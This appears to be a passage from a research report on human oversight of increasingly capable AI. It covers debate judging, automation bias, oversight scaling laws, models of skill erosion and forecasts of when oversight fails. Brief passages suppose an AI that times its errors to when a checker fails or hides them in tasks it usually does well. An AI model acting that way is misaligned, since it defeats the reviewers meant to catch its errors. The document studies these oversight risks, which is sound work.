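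The improvement is encouraging, but 58% is not much better than tossing a coin. The percentages fit 53 right answers from 92 people, which gives a 95% confidence interval of roughly 47% to 67%. A weighted vote among several judges reached 65%. Carro and colleagues' debaters had no hidden text to quote, which may be the main reason their judges did so much worse than Khan and colleagues' judges. The experiments also differed in their questions, their debaters and how carefully they selected judges.

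### When experts defer to the AI

To catch an error, a reviewer has to examine the case independently and also have the skill to find what is wrong. Her catch rate is roughly the product of the two:

catch rate = share of cases examined × chance of finding the error when examining it

Suppose an expert finds 90% of the errors in the cases she examines, and a trainee finds 60%. If the expert trusts the AI enough to examine only half of the cases, while the trainee examines 80%, the expert catches 45% of all errors and the trainee 48%. Automation bias has then cancelled the advantage of expertise. It also reduces the benefit of training. Training that raises a reviewer's detection rate from 60% to 90% increases the share of all errors she catches by 27 percentage points if she examines 90% of cases, but by only nine points if she examines 30%.

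In their second experiment, Recchia and colleagues separately recruited ten people to answer the same 48 questions without seeing GPT-4's answers. This group also averaged 73%, but individual scores varied widely, with a standard deviation of 12 points. Two of the ten scored 88% and 90%, higher than any of the 106 people who had seen the AI's answers, and two others scored 50% and 58%.

Among people who had seen the AI's answers, the standard deviation of scores was only four to six points. Luck alone would produce a spread of about six points if each person had an independent 74% chance of getting each question right. The most likely explanation is that people mostly gave the same answers as the AI, which would have helped the weakest people and held back the strongest. This is tentative because the comparison group had only ten people, but it is what one would expect if automation bias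 made skill matter less.

Experience in medicine, law or invented languages made no significant difference to how well the freelancers did. This is weak evidence that expertise doesn't help, because the analysis pooled all subjects, and a medical background is very unlikely to help with Lojban.

Evidence from actual experts points the same way. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) mentions a 2020 study in which dermatologists did worse with the AI's help when the AI was wrong, as did the radiologists in Hall's mammogram experiment. Mitchell and colleagues say experts are especially likely to rely too much on AI just outside their own specialty, for example when an experienced developer has an agent write code in a language new to her. They also describe approval fatigue, in which people who have to approve many steps in a row stop paying attention to what they are approving.

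Some people rely on the AI too little. In the workshops behind *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025), most participants who had to oversee an AI that graded student tests started by grading all the tests themselves and comparing the results. This avoids deference but loses the time the AI was supposed to save. It also works only if the overseer can do the task at least as well as the AI, so it doesn't help people supervise an AI that knows more than they do.

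Centaur chess suggests that deferring to a much stronger AI can be rational. Vaccaro and colleagues (2024), cited by Recchia and colleagues, reviewed 106 experiments and found that people and AI together typically did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better than the people, and better than either alone when the people were better. Gaube and colleagues use "synergy" to describe people following a system's good outputs, overriding its bad ones and doing better than either would alone. These results suggest that synergy becomes harder to achieve as AI overtakes the people supervising it.

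An employer who rewards reviewers for overall accuracy may therefore be paying them to defer to the AI. Rewarding them for catching planted errors avoids this, because a reviewer who always agrees with it earns nothing.

Forming a view before seeing the AI's answer might also help. Some of Bowman and colleagues' participants asked the chatbot for facts and definitions before asking about the question itself, and one said this kept her from being primed to believe a false answer. But Recchia and colleagues taught their first group the same technique, and that group still caught few errors. The technique probably works better for reviewers who know enough to form a view.

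### How oversight skill rises with general ability

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, propose a formula for how an overseer's success depends on ability. They treat oversight as a game and apply the Elo formula to it. Each player, whether overseer or AI, has a rating for general ability, g, and a separate rating for skill in its role, E. The two are related as follows:

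- E = E_low if g is below a threshold g₁
- E = E_low + m × (g − g₁) if g is between g₁ and a second threshold g₂
- E = E_high if g is above g₂

Below g₁, a player is too weak to understand the task, so a bit more general ability doesn't help. Kenton and colleagues' weakest judge may have been below g₁. Above g₂, the player already does the task as well as anyone can. Between g₁ and g₂, a player gains m points of skill for each point of general ability, where m is the slope.

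Overseers and the AI they oversee have separate slopes. If an overseer's slope is 0.5, losing 100 points of general ability lowers her oversight skill by 50 points and her chance of winning an even contest from 50% to 43%. If she is well above g₂, the same loss has no effect on her oversight skill. If her slope is steeper than the AI's, she gains on the AI when both improve equally in general ability. A later section uses these slopes to calculate how far a change in human ability moves the failure date.

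Engels and colleagues measured how much debating and judging skill rise with general ability by having models of different strengths debate and judge one another. They used each model's rating on Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare chatbots' answers, as the measure of its general ability. Models with higher ratings were better judges but hardly better debaters. If this held for people, smarter AI debaters would not become harder to judge, and improving the judges would help.

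But the judges were all models, so the slope for people could be quite different. The results varied across the four question sets, and on one of them neither judges nor debaters improved much. Recchia and colleagues also object that the questions stayed equally hard throughout. A stronger judge may have known more of the answers already, without being any better at assessing arguments. The slope might be much flatter on questions that no judge could answer alone.

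### Chains of overseers

A person doesn't have to supervise the strongest AI directly. She could oversee a slightly stronger AI, which, once she trusts it, oversees a stronger one, and so on. Engels and colleagues assume that every step has to succeed, so the chance that the whole chain succeeds is the product of its steps:

P = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ

Ten steps that each succeed 95% of the time give a chain that succeeds only 60% of the time. More steps make each gap smaller, and therefore easier to bridge, but they also create more chances to fail. If both slopes are 1 and the steps are equally large, the product becomes

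P = [1 / (1 + 10^((D/n − A)/400))]^n

where D is the total gap in general ability, n is the number of steps and A is the overseer's advantage, in rating points, over an AI of equal general ability. For a total gap of 400 points, this gives:

| Steps | No advantage (A = 0) | Overseer's advantage of 400 points |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9% | 50% |
| 2 | 6% | 58% |
| 3 | 3% | 56% |
| 4 | 2% | 52% |

Splitting up the gap therefore helps only if the task already favours the overseer. If a person does the first step and AI systems do the rest, her skill affects only p₁, but no later step can make up for a loss there. If p₁ falls from 90% to 80%, the whole chain becomes 11% less likely to succeed. The formula also assumes that the steps are independent, but if the AI systems share a blind spot, an error that gets past one of them may get past them all.

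Engels and colleagues use the slopes they measured to estimate that debate has a 51.7% chance of success at a 400-point gap, barely better than the 50% a judge would get by picking a side at random. This is also an extrapolation, because the models they list span only 274 points on Chatbot Arena.

### Proofs that a computer can check

On some tasks, a computer can do most of the checking, so the overseer needs much less skill. Lean is a programming language for writing mathematical statements and proofs precisely enough for a computer to check. A small program at Lean's core confirms that each step follows from the definitions, axioms and earlier results. If it accepts a proof, the theorem as written is true given those axioms, however long or strange the argument is. Some of the AI proofs of 2026 have passed this check, so mathematicians can rely on them without following every step.

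In Engels and colleagues' terms, an overseer who uses Lean to catch invalid steps needs very little ability to reach the upper plateau. A more capable AI is no more likely to get an invalid step accepted, unless it finds a flaw in the checker. Oversight might therefore never fail for this kind of error, even if human mathematicians became much worse at following proofs.

People still have to check that the formal statement matches what they meant. Suppose a firm wants proof that a program sorts lists correctly, but the formal statement requires only that the output be in ascending order. A program that always returns an empty list meets this requirement, because the output doesn't have to contain the same items as the input. Lean would accept the proof, but the program would be useless. If a theorem's assumptions contradict each other, anything follows from them, so the proof is valid but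 worthless. Reviewers also need to check that nobody has added a convenient new axiom, although Lean can list the axioms a proof relies on.

How much skill this takes depends on the theorem. A statement about whole numbers may fit on one line, while one in modern geometry can rest on a long series of definitions. Many of these come from a shared library that other mathematicians have already used and checked, but someone who understands the subject has to check any new ones. If an AI also writes the formal statement, the overseer must again check the work of a system that may know more than she does, though a page of definitions is much easier to check than a hundred pages of proof.

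Most work that needs oversight has no exact statement to prove. Nobody can write down in Lean what makes a treatment plan right for a patient or a summary fair to its source. Software is in between. A firm could ask for a proof that a program never sends customer data outside the firm's network, but one of its engineers would first have to recognise this risk.

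## Mathematical models of skill loss under improving AI

On most work, a less skilled overseer catches fewer errors. To account for this, a forecaster needs a rule for how human skill changes as AI improves, and several research groups proposed such rules in 2026. In most of these rules, people lose skills they don't use and rebuild them through practice. The rules differ on who decides how much people practise and on whether the loss stops by itself.

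### A better checker and a weaker reserve

Gan and Gan model an organisation whose reviewers use an automated checker that sometimes stops working. In each period the organisation decides how much practice and training to pay for, and skill then changes as follows:

skill next period = q × skill now + new practice and training

Here q is the share of skill that survives from one period to the next. The organisation knows that skill fades and chooses the policy that minimises the cost of practice and training plus the expected harm from missed errors.

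A better checker makes human skill less valuable while the checker works. In the numerical example, reviewers with the highest level of skill raise detection from 47% to 87% alongside the weakest checker, but only from 99.1% to 99.9% alongside the strongest. An organisation with the strongest checker therefore has little reason to pay for practice, and this shows when the checker fails:

| Checker | Routine work kept for practice | Errors caught while it works | Caught when it first fails | Caught ten periods later |
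|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weakest | 100% | 86.8% | 75.0% | 77.8% |
| Middle | 31% | 91.1% | 50.0% | 74.6% |
| Strongest | 0% | 99.3% | 21.5% | 71.5% |

The organisation in this example bears all the harm from the errors it misses, so it is not being careless. The strongest checker is also the best choice on average, since over a long run an organisation using it misses 8.8% of errors, compared with 15.0% for one using the weakest. If an organisation with the middle checker bears only 30% of the harm, it keeps less than a quarter as much skill as it would if it bore all the harm, and detection at the first failure drops from 50% to 23%.

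The average would not be very reassuring if the errors came from an AI that could choose when to make them. Such an AI would wait for the checker to fail after a long period of working well, when 78.5% of errors get past the owner of the strongest checker.

Gan and Gan chose the numbers for illustration, including the assumptions that reviewers lose 15% of their skill each period and that the checker is unavailable a fifth of the time. The direction of the effect holds more generally, because it requires only diminishing returns from extra evidence. The effect could reverse if a tool made skill more useful, as a scanner might if only an expert could interpret its warnings.

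### Hits, false alarms and d′

A reviewer could catch every error by rejecting everything, so her catch rate means little without her false-alarm rate, the share of sound work she flags. The measure d′ (pronounced "d-prime") combines the two:

d′ = z(catch rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

The function z converts a percentage into standard deviations on a normal curve, so z(50%) is 0 and z(5%) is −1.645. Suppose the reviewer feels some degree of suspicion about each piece of work and flags it if her suspicion exceeds a cutoff. Then d′ is the difference between her average suspicion of faulty work and of sound work, in standard deviations.

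Without its checker, the middle organisation catches 50% of errors with 5% false alarms, so its d′ is 1.645. If its reviewers lowered their cutoff until they flagged 20% of sound work, they would catch 78.9% of errors with the same d′. A target for oversight should therefore specify a false-alarm rate as well as a catch rate. An organisation whose checker fails can also lower its reviewers' cutoff that day, if it can accept delaying more of the work.

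When two sources of evidence are independent, their squared d′ values add. The middle organisation's reviewers contribute 2.71, of which 0.25 requires no special training. The checker contributes 6.25, and the total of 8.96 corresponds to a d′ of 2.99 and a catch rate of 91.1%. To catch 90% of errors without the checker, the reviewers would need a squared d′ of 8.56, which takes 3.4 times as much trained skill as they have.

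### Skill to last until help arrives

Training that begins when the checker fails comes too late for the first decisions. Suppose an organisation needs a skill level of 1, loses 10% of its skill each period and gets nothing from new training until four periods after the failure. If it starts at exactly 1, its skill falls to 0.90, 0.81 and then 0.729 by the fourth decision. To have 1 left at that point, it must start with

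1 / 0.9³ = 1.372

If the required level were the skill needed to catch 90% of errors in the previous example, an organisation without this reserve would be catching about 81% by the fourth decision.

The reserve grows quickly with the delay. If new training took ten periods to help, the organisation would need about 2.6 times the required level (1/0.9⁹). It could keep a smaller reserve if trainees were already due to qualify or if working without the checker restored some skill. It could also suspend the work until the checker was back, which would often be cheaper than keeping a large reserve of experts.

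### Testing reviewers with planted errors

Gan and Gan propose to measure all this by planting known errors in work that experts have already verified. People would review new cases with and without the checker, and the organisation would record their catches and false alarms. Repeating the test and keeping records of practice and training would show how fast skill fades and how much each hour of practice restores.

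The same test can measure automation bias. If reviewers use the checker well and its evidence is independent of theirs, their squared d′ with the checker should equal their squared d′ without it plus the checker's own squared d′. A shortfall means that reviewers are deferring to the checker or that both notice the same things. Testing the checker alone on recent work can also reveal that it has got worse.

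Measuring a gradual loss takes many cases. With 100 faulty and 100 sound cases, the standard error of the squared d′ is about 0.8, more than twice the 0.37 that the middle organisation would lose in a period without practice. By a rough calculation, detecting that loss reliably would take nearly 40 times as many cases in each test. A large firm could reach that number by pooling its reviewers' results, but a small team would have to wait several periods for the loss to become large enough to detect.

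Gan and Gan suggest finding out whether the checker causes the loss by giving it to teams in a random order and testing everyone without it before and after. A second random assignment would give some teams extra training. This design would have settled much of the argument about the Polish endoscopists. But it can measure only how well people catch the kinds of error somebody thought to plant, and an overseer of advanced AI may also have to catch kinds that nobody anticipated.

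### When delegation feeds on itself

In Gan and Gan's model, an organisation that loses its checker starts rebuilding at once. Park, Kim and Han (2026), in *The enrichment paradox*, describe a loss that reinforces itself instead. They track human capability H and delegation D, the share of tasks people hand to AI, both on a scale from 0 to 1:

dH/dt = α(H + ε)(1 − H)(1 − D) − βHD

dD/dt = γ(K − H)D(1 − D) + δD(1 − D)D̄

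The first equation gives the rate at which capability changes. People learn at a rate set by α, but only from the tasks they still do themselves (1 − D). They learn slowly when they know almost nothing or almost everything, but with the small constant ε, they can relearn even from zero. They forget at a rate set by β, in proportion to how much they delegate (D).

In the second equation, K is the AI's capability. People delegate more when K exceeds H and when others delegate more (D̄ is the average level of delegation). As they delegate, H falls, which makes the AI look even better. For any K below 1, the equations have two stable outcomes: people keep all their skill and delegate nothing, or they delegate everything and have no skill left.

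Park and colleagues then simulated 100 people over 200 time steps. With K below 0.80, average capability stayed above 0.80. It fell to 0.59 at K = 0.85, 0.16 at 0.90 and 0.045 at 0.95. They conclude that capability collapses once K passes a threshold of about 0.85.

That threshold probably depends heavily on the simulated people's starting capability, which was about 0.8, so an AI with a K of 0.85 was already better than most of them. When Park and colleagues solved the equations for people who started at 0.95 and delegated very little, capability stayed near 1 for every K below 1. They attribute the simulation's collapse at a lower K to random fluctuations that push people into the low-skill outcome. Their robustness checks on the threshold varied the rates of learning, forgetting and adoption, but not the starting capability.

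The benefit of compulsory practice is also smaller than it sounds. At a K of 0.9, doing 20% of tasks without AI raises final capability by 92%, from 0.159 to 0.305, but people still lose over 60% of the skill they started with. Final capability exceeds 0.5, the level that Park and colleagues treat as resilient, only when people do 40% of tasks without AI.

They also describe the loss as practically irreversible and say that, even with AI removed, recovering from zero to half of full capability would take about 2,000 time units. Their own equation gives about 92. They apparently based the larger figure on the very slow learning rate at zero, ignoring that learning speeds up as people regain skill. People who delegate everything lose half their skill in about 23 units, so relearning is slower than forgetting in this model, but it does not take the centuries they warn of.

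### Does the threshold model fit the data?

Park and colleagues estimate the forgetting rate β separately from studies of students, endoscopists, pilots and drivers who use satellite navigation. In each case they have one measured decline and choose the β that reproduces it. This method would fit any decline perfectly, so the fits can't confirm the model, as the researchers acknowledge.

One of these rates produces a poor forecast. The rate for endoscopists, based on the disputed Polish result, is about 2% a week. If it continued for a year, the doctors would lose 64% of their ability, and their detection rate would fall from 28% to about 10%. But the Japanese hospital with AI in half of its rooms saw no decline in three years. The full equations would predict a smaller fall because doctors also practise on days without AI, but then the fitted rate leaves out something important.

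Two of the inputs don't measure lost skill. The 17% for students is the gap between the chatbot group and the control group in the Turkish trial, not a decline in anyone's ability. For pilots, Park and colleagues treat a 38% failure rate on basic awareness tasks in a simulator as a 38% loss of ability. If everyone's score fell from 72 to 68 on a test with a pass mark of 70, scores would drop by less than 6%, but the failure rate would rise from zero to 100%.

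The test with the most data uses PISA mathematics scores from 15 countries. The model accounts for 94.6% of the variation in scores with three fitted parameters. The test measures delegation by the spread of internet access between 2003 and 2022, so it covers almost no use of AI chatbots. Anything else that grew steadily over those years might have fitted about as well.

The fit may also be due in large part to the countries' starting points. The equations need an initial capability for each country, most likely its first PISA score. Countries with high scores in 2003 mostly still had high scores later, and any model that starts from the right scores will reproduce that pattern. If the model does start from those scores, the comparison with rival models is also unfair, because Park and colleagues count each country's starting point as a parameter in the exponential model but not in their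 own.

Park and colleagues place real AI systems on the scale by dividing a model's score on four professional and academic tests by an expert's score. GPT-4 averaged 0.86 in March 2023, so it had already crossed the threshold, and models released by early 2025 reached 0.94 to 0.96. At 0.95 the simulation ends with almost no human skill. No such collapse is visible yet, more than three years after GPT-4 crossed the threshold, but the simulation's time steps have no fixed length, so it cannot be used to predict when the collapse should happen. This makes the threshold of little use to a forecaster. Park and colleagues themselves call the threshold a hypothesis.

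The idea of two stable outcomes doesn't depend on their numbers, though. Huang and Vishnoi (2026), in *Path Dependence under Adaptive AI Delegation*, find them in a model where people delegate more when work with AI appears to go better than work without it. Skill settles at a single level if delegation stays fixed, but when delegation responds to results, small differences in starting skill can lead to very different outcomes. Better AI then causes more people to end up in the low-skill one. *Modeling the Coevolution of Human Skills and AI Adoption* (2026) finds that the low-skill outcome disappears if people get enough practice while they work with AI. *Human-AI Productivity Paradoxes* (2026) shows that better AI can lower long-run productivity if people ignore what using it does to their skills.

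### Firms that keep people in practice

Employers influence how much people delegate to AI. *Managing the Human Fallback* (Singh, Ghosh and Dai, 2026) models a firm whose AI does better work than its staff but sometimes fails, and a worker then has to take over. In the model, letting workers do more of the task lowers output today but preserves the skill they need when the AI fails.

In this model, skill stays constant if workers remain involved in at least the following share of the work:

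minimum share = a / (a + b × f)

Here a is how fast unused skill erodes, b is how fast involved workers learn and f is how often the AI fails. With the rates from one of Singh and colleagues' examples (a = 0.3 and b = 0.5), the minimum share is 57% when the AI fails 45% of the time, 86% when it fails 10% of the time and 98% when it fails 1% of the time. In this model, people learn from the AI's failures, so as failures become rarer, people must be involved in more of the work to see enough of them. *The Institutional Window* (2026) applies the formula to radiology and finds that radiologists would have to read more than nine in ten cases without decisive help from AI.

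This result depends heavily on the assumption that people learn nothing from checking correct work. *The Institutional Window* relaxes this assumption and correctly concludes that the minimum share still rises with reliability unless checking a correct answer teaches exactly as much as diagnosing a failure. But the rise can be tiny. If checking a correct answer teaches half as much as diagnosing a failure, the minimum share in the example rises only from 52% to 54% as the AI's failure rate falls from 10% to 1%. How much reviewers learn from checking correct AI work is therefore worth measuring, and fairly easy to measure.

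A firm may not choose to maintain skill anyway. If workers can't leave for a competitor, the firm keeps the least skilled most involved in the work, because they gain the most skill and so provide the most protection against AI failures for the AI output given up. It involves everyone less as it expects failures to become rarer. If workers can move, firms also compete for them by offering jobs that build skill, and may then invest most in people who are almost as good as the AI. This would be better for oversight, since a small group of strong reviewers is probably more useful than many adequate ones.

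Singh and colleagues' model is a poor guide to hidden errors, because everyone in it knows when the AI has failed. It also assumes that workers who are at least as good as the AI keep their skill without practice, which rules out the skill loss people fear among top experts.

*The Capability Transfer* (2026) describes a related model by Caosun and Aral, in which AI leaves workers worse off over their careers than if they had never had it. This happens when whoever decides how much to use AI has a shorter time horizon than the worker, or ignores the skill's value to her. A manager who expects to leave in two years could easily fit that description. Output rises whether or not skills are eroding, so the manager would see nothing wrong in the firm's results.

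### Paying people to stay vigilant

Reviewers who still have the skill may stop using it if they almost never find errors. Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder* summarises work by Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon, who found that keeping people vigilant costs more as AI makes fewer errors. Firms may then delay adopting AI, rely on it alone and accept occasional failures, or prefer a less reliable system. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) cites a similar 2020 result by Athey and colleagues, who found that an organisation might invest less in AI reliability to give people a reason to stay attentive.

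*Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (2026) proves a more general version. If pay depends only on whether the final answer is right, the cost of getting any given level of effort grows without limit as the AI's error rate approaches zero.

As an AI gets more accurate, a firm can need a larger bonus to get a reviewer to check its work. Suppose checking a case carefully costs the reviewer $1 worth of effort and catches 90% of errors, while not checking catches none. The firm pays her a bonus whenever the final answer is right. If the AI is wrong in 10% of cases, checking raises her chance of the bonus by nine percentage points, so the bonus must be at least about $11 to make checking worth her effort. If the AI is wrong in 1% of cases, the bonus must be at least about $111, and the firm pays it nearly every time because the answer is nearly always right.

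Planted errors would solve this part of the problem. If the firm plants an error in 5% of cases and pays the reviewer $22 for each one she catches, checking is just worth her effort, however rarely the AI is wrong. She catches a planted error in 4.5% of cases, so the firm pays about $1 per case. This works only if she can't tell planted errors from real ones. The firm could instead fine her for each error she misses, but at an error rate of 1% the fine would have to be about $111, which few reviewers would accept.

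Wharton's article also suggests using AI that is predictably strong at some tasks and weak at others, so that reviewers know where to look. That would help with ordinary mistakes, but not against an AI that hides its errors in tasks it normally does well.

### The collapse of shared knowledge

A reviewer also relies on textbooks, colleagues and public forums, which can decline even if her own skill doesn't. *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse* (Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar, 2026) divides knowledge into general knowledge, which a community shares, and knowledge of a particular case. A doctor who diagnoses a patient learns about that patient and also adds a little to general medical knowledge. She makes the effort for the patient's sake, so if AI can provide the diagnosis, she puts in less effort and the community loses her contribution.

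General knowledge X changes from one period to the next as follows, in simplified notation:

1/X(next) = 1/(X + E) + V

E is what people's combined learning adds to general knowledge, X, and V is how much the world changes, which makes old knowledge out of date. With V at 0.1 and E at 5, X stays at 5. If AI leads people to learn less and E falls to 2, X settles at about 3.6. People with less general knowledge also gain less from studying a particular case, so they make even less effort and X falls further.

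This spiral ends in total collapse if the elasticity of effort, the percentage by which effort falls when the reward for it falls by 1%, is above 4. When X is close to zero, the effort needed to maintain it is proportional to X², while the reward for effort is proportional to the square root of X. With an elasticity of 4, actual effort is also proportional to X², so it shrinks at the same rate as the effort needed. With a higher elasticity, it shrinks faster and falls short of what is needed, so knowledge declines to zero.

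An elasticity of 4 is a strong response, meaning that a 10% lower reward for learning cuts effort by about a third. Above this value, a community with plenty of general knowledge can sustain it if AI's advice is not too accurate, but past a certain accuracy, knowledge collapses from any starting point. Below 4, general knowledge does not collapse, although more accurate AI still reduces it. In both cases people are best off with AI of limited accuracy, so Acemoglu and colleagues consider whether a regulator should make AI's advice less precise.

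Kallel and El Louadi (2026) write in *The tragedy of the cognitive commons* that nobody has measured this elasticity. They expect it to differ between fields, because professional standards and curiosity keep some people learning however capable AI is. Their simplified model defines elasticity as the response to AI's accuracy, not to the reward for effort, so a researcher who measured that version couldn't compare the result with 4.

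Kallel and El Louadi also point out that people may use the time AI saves them to work on harder problems, and so add to general knowledge in other ways. The number of questions on Stack Overflow fell by about a quarter in the six months after ChatGPT's release, relative to comparable sites. This fits the model, but people may have moved the same reasoning to private chats and company wikis.

The assumption that only people create general knowledge is out of date in some fields. In an extension of the model, AI also adds to this knowledge, so the stock never falls to zero, although more accurate advice still reduces it. Acemoglu and colleagues expect AI to add knowledge mainly where a computer can check the results, as in mathematics, where AI has since proved major theorems. The main model fits fields like medicine or law better, but even there it assumes that advice about a case is useless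 to someone without general knowledge, whereas the right pill helps a patient even if no one understands why it works.

### Observations that would separate the models

| Model | What declines | Effect of better AI | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gan and Gan | Practice and training that organisations pay for | Weak detection when the checker fails, then recovery | Organisations with better checkers keep just as much skill |
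| Park and colleagues | Skill, as people delegate more | Sudden collapse and slow recovery | Skill falls gradually, or people relearn quickly |
| Singh and colleagues | Skill that workers need when AI fails | People need to do more of the work to stay in practice | People learn as much from correct AI work as from failures |
| Bastani and Cachon | Effort | Vigilance costs more | Reviewers stay vigilant for the same pay as errors become rarer |
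| Acemoglu and colleagues | Shared knowledge | Less learning, possibly collapse | People put the effort they save into new shared knowledge |

Several of these could be true at once, in different jobs or in the same one. A firm could distinguish lost effort from lost skill by starting to pay reviewers well for each planted error they catch. Reviewers who had only stopped trying would recover their detection rate within days, whereas those who had lost skill would need months of practice.

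Gan and Gan's model and Singh and colleagues' model differ on how much practice workers will get after a checker is upgraded to find more errors but still breaks down just as often. Gan and Gan predict that the organisation will cut back on practice. In Singh and colleagues' model, the firm leaves practice unchanged if workers can't move to a competitor, and increases it if they can. Many firms make upgrades like this every few months, so they could already check their training records to see which prediction is right.

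Models with two stable outcomes predict that some people will keep nearly all their skill while others using the same AI lose most of theirs. An average would hide this split, so researchers need each person's results over time. *Modeling the Coevolution of Human Skills and AI Adoption* recommends tracking how consistently people keep the same AI habits, as well as how much unaided skill they retain. In that model, skill levels diverge most among people who rarely change their habits.

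Only the model of shared knowledge predicts harm to people who don't use AI. A programmer who avoids AI would still find fewer answers online and fewer colleagues who could explain an error to her. If people who don't use AI get worse at finding planted errors in fields where most others use it, but not in fields where few do, lack of personal practice can't explain the decline.

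## How a rise or fall in human ability moves the date of oversight failure

Turning a model of skill loss into a forecast means estimating when people will stop catching enough errors. That date depends on how close they already are to failing and on how fast their abilities and the AI's are changing.

### A formula for the failure date

Suppose a reviewer still meets her target, but would miss it if the AI gained another M Elo points on her. If the AI gains a points a year and she gains h, oversight fails after T years, where

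T = M / (a − h)

If the human overseer is losing skill, her rate of improvement, h, is negative and oversight fails sooner. If she improves at least as fast as the AI, oversight never fails.

The reviewer's current catch rate and her target determine the margin M. Someone who catches 96.6% of errors leads the AI by about 580 points, and catching 90% requires a lead of about 380, so a 90% target leaves her a margin of 200 points. The table assumes this margin, and the rates of change are also assumptions.

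| AI's gain per year (a) | People lose 20 points a year | People stay the same | People gain 20 points a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 points | 10.9 months | 12 months | 13.3 months |
| 90 points | 21.8 months | 26.7 months | 34.3 months |
| 40 points | 3.3 years | 5 years | 10 years |

The human trend matters most if AI progress slows. If AI gains 200 points a year, the failure dates for people gaining 20 points a year and people losing 20 are less than two and a half months apart. If AI gains only 40, they are nearly seven years apart. In this slower case, human improvement also moves the date more than decline does. Gaining 20 points a year delays failure by five years, while losing 20 brings it forward by only 20 months.

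The choice of target catch rate can matter more than either. Lowering it from 90% to 80% adds about 140 points to M, which delays failure by eight and a half months even in the fast case. Two forecasters who agree about AI progress and human ability could therefore still put the failure date most of a year apart if they set different targets.

### How fast AI and people change

The slow case matches the pace at which chess engines improved between 2006 and 2023. The middle case is a rough estimate for today's general-purpose models. In early 2025, the strongest model in Engels and colleagues' experiments had a Chatbot Arena rating of 1,377. About 20 months later, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon has a rating of 1,527 on the same site, now called Arena, which is 150 points higher. These ratings measure which models' answers people prefer, not how well the models hide errors, and the scale may have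 shifted in between. The fast case is about double the middle case's pace.

For people, the best evidence comes as odds ratios or percentages. If each question or patient counts as a game, an odds ratio converts to 400 × log10(odds ratio) Elo points:

| Change in unaided performance | Odds ratio | Elo points |
|---|---|---|
| Polish endoscopists after AI arrived (Budzyń and colleagues) | 0.69 | −64 |
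| Former AI users against controls, second fraction experiment (Liu and colleagues) | 0.73 | −54 |
| Experienced Norwegian endoscopists after AI (Pedersen and colleagues) | 0.93 | −13 |
| Students allowed AI while studying, immediate test (Contractor and Reyes) | 1.32 | +48 |

The Polish figure could understate the loss because many patients had no adenoma to find. If 40% of all the patients had one, the figure would be about −114. It could also overstate the loss if changes in the patients or the workload explain part of the fall.

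None of these figures is a yearly rate. To lose 20 points a year, people would have to suffer a loss as large as the one in the fraction experiment about every three years, and no study has followed anyone for long enough to show that. A single lasting change S is easier to justify, and it simply changes the margin:

T = (M + S) / (a − h)

If Poland's 64-point fall were real and permanent, oversight would fail about four months earlier in the fast case and 19 months earlier in the slow one.

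Uncertainty about the pace of AI progress moves the date much further than changes in human ability do. METR would not have been surprised if Anthropic's pace were anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times the earlier one. If the earlier pace was 100 points a year, which is also an assumption, failure is 8 to 18.5 months away even if human ability stays the same.

Progress could also keep accelerating. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, sees no clear bottleneck and says a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds its own successors, less than a year away. If AI's yearly gain starts at 200 points and doubles every year, oversight fails after about nine months. A rise or fall in human ability of 20 points a year moves that date by about half a month.

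A slowdown in AI progress would have the opposite effect. *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (2026) disputes the exponential trend in METR's data, but an exponential fits the 15 leading models it covers very closely, and progress has sped up since. Epoch AI finds that the best score on its capabilities index has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning. If progress slowed in the same proportion, 90 Elo points a year would become about 39, almost exactly the slow case. That seems unlikely at the moment, but a ten-year forecast should allow for it.

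### The same forecast with time horizons

A forecaster can also assume that oversight fails when the AI's time horizon reaches some length H*. If the horizon is now H and doubles every d months, failure comes after

d × log2(H*/H) months

Suppose an AI's horizon is 16 hours and doubles every four months, and oversight fails when it reaches 128 hours. Failure is then three doublings, or 12 months, away. If experts become slower and need 25% longer for every task, the same AI has a horizon of 20 hours. That is log2(1.25) = 0.32 doublings closer to 128 hours, so oversight fails about 1.3 months sooner. If experts instead need only 80% of their original time, it fails about 1.3 months later.

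The four-month doubling time is a common working assumption. In *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), a researcher at a leading AI company says they plan on roughly that pace. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gives doubling times of 196 days for 2019 to 2025, 131 days since 2023 and 89 days since 2024. At these rates, a 25% slowdown among experts moves the date of oversight failure by 63, 42 and 29 days respectively.

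Measurement errors are larger than that. METR's interval for Claude Opus 4.5 runs from 170 to 729 minutes, or 2.1 doublings, which is more than eight months at the assumed pace. Its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55% when METR changed its tasks and testing software, about twice the effect of experts slowing down by a quarter. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026) also criticises the statistics behind the trend.

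Forecasters also misjudge the trend. *I underestimated AI capabilities again* forecasts a time horizon of about 24 hours by the end of 2026, with a 20th percentile of 15 hours and an 80th of 40. Claude Opus 4.6 had already reached about 12 hours early that year. If the horizon doubles every four months, even the range from 15 to 40 hours spans nearly six months of progress.

Letting the experts use AI shortens the measured horizon, though *WeirdML Time Horizons* predicts a smaller effect on the doubling time. If AI help made experts twice as fast, the horizon would halve and the forecast date would be four months later. That shift is larger than any measured loss of skill would cause, but it wouldn't help an overseer who has to check the AI without AI help.

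### When a stronger AI is no harder to oversee

The first formula assumes that a point of general ability is worth the same to both sides. With Engels and colleagues' separate slopes, m_G for the overseer and m_H for the AI, the failure date becomes

T = M / (m_H × a − m_G × h)

M is now the margin in oversight skill. If the AI gains 200 points a year, M is 200 and m_G is 1, the AI's slope makes an enormous difference:

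| AI's slope (m_H) | People lose 20 points a year | People stay the same | People gain 20 points a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.9 months | 12 months | 13.3 months |
| 0.1 | 5 years | 10 years | Never |
| 0 | 10 years | Never | Never |

When m_H is zero, only a decline in human ability, not AI progress, can make oversight fail. The debate results come close to this case, since stronger models were hardly better at misleading a judge. If that also held for human judges, keeping them skilled would matter more than slowing AI progress.

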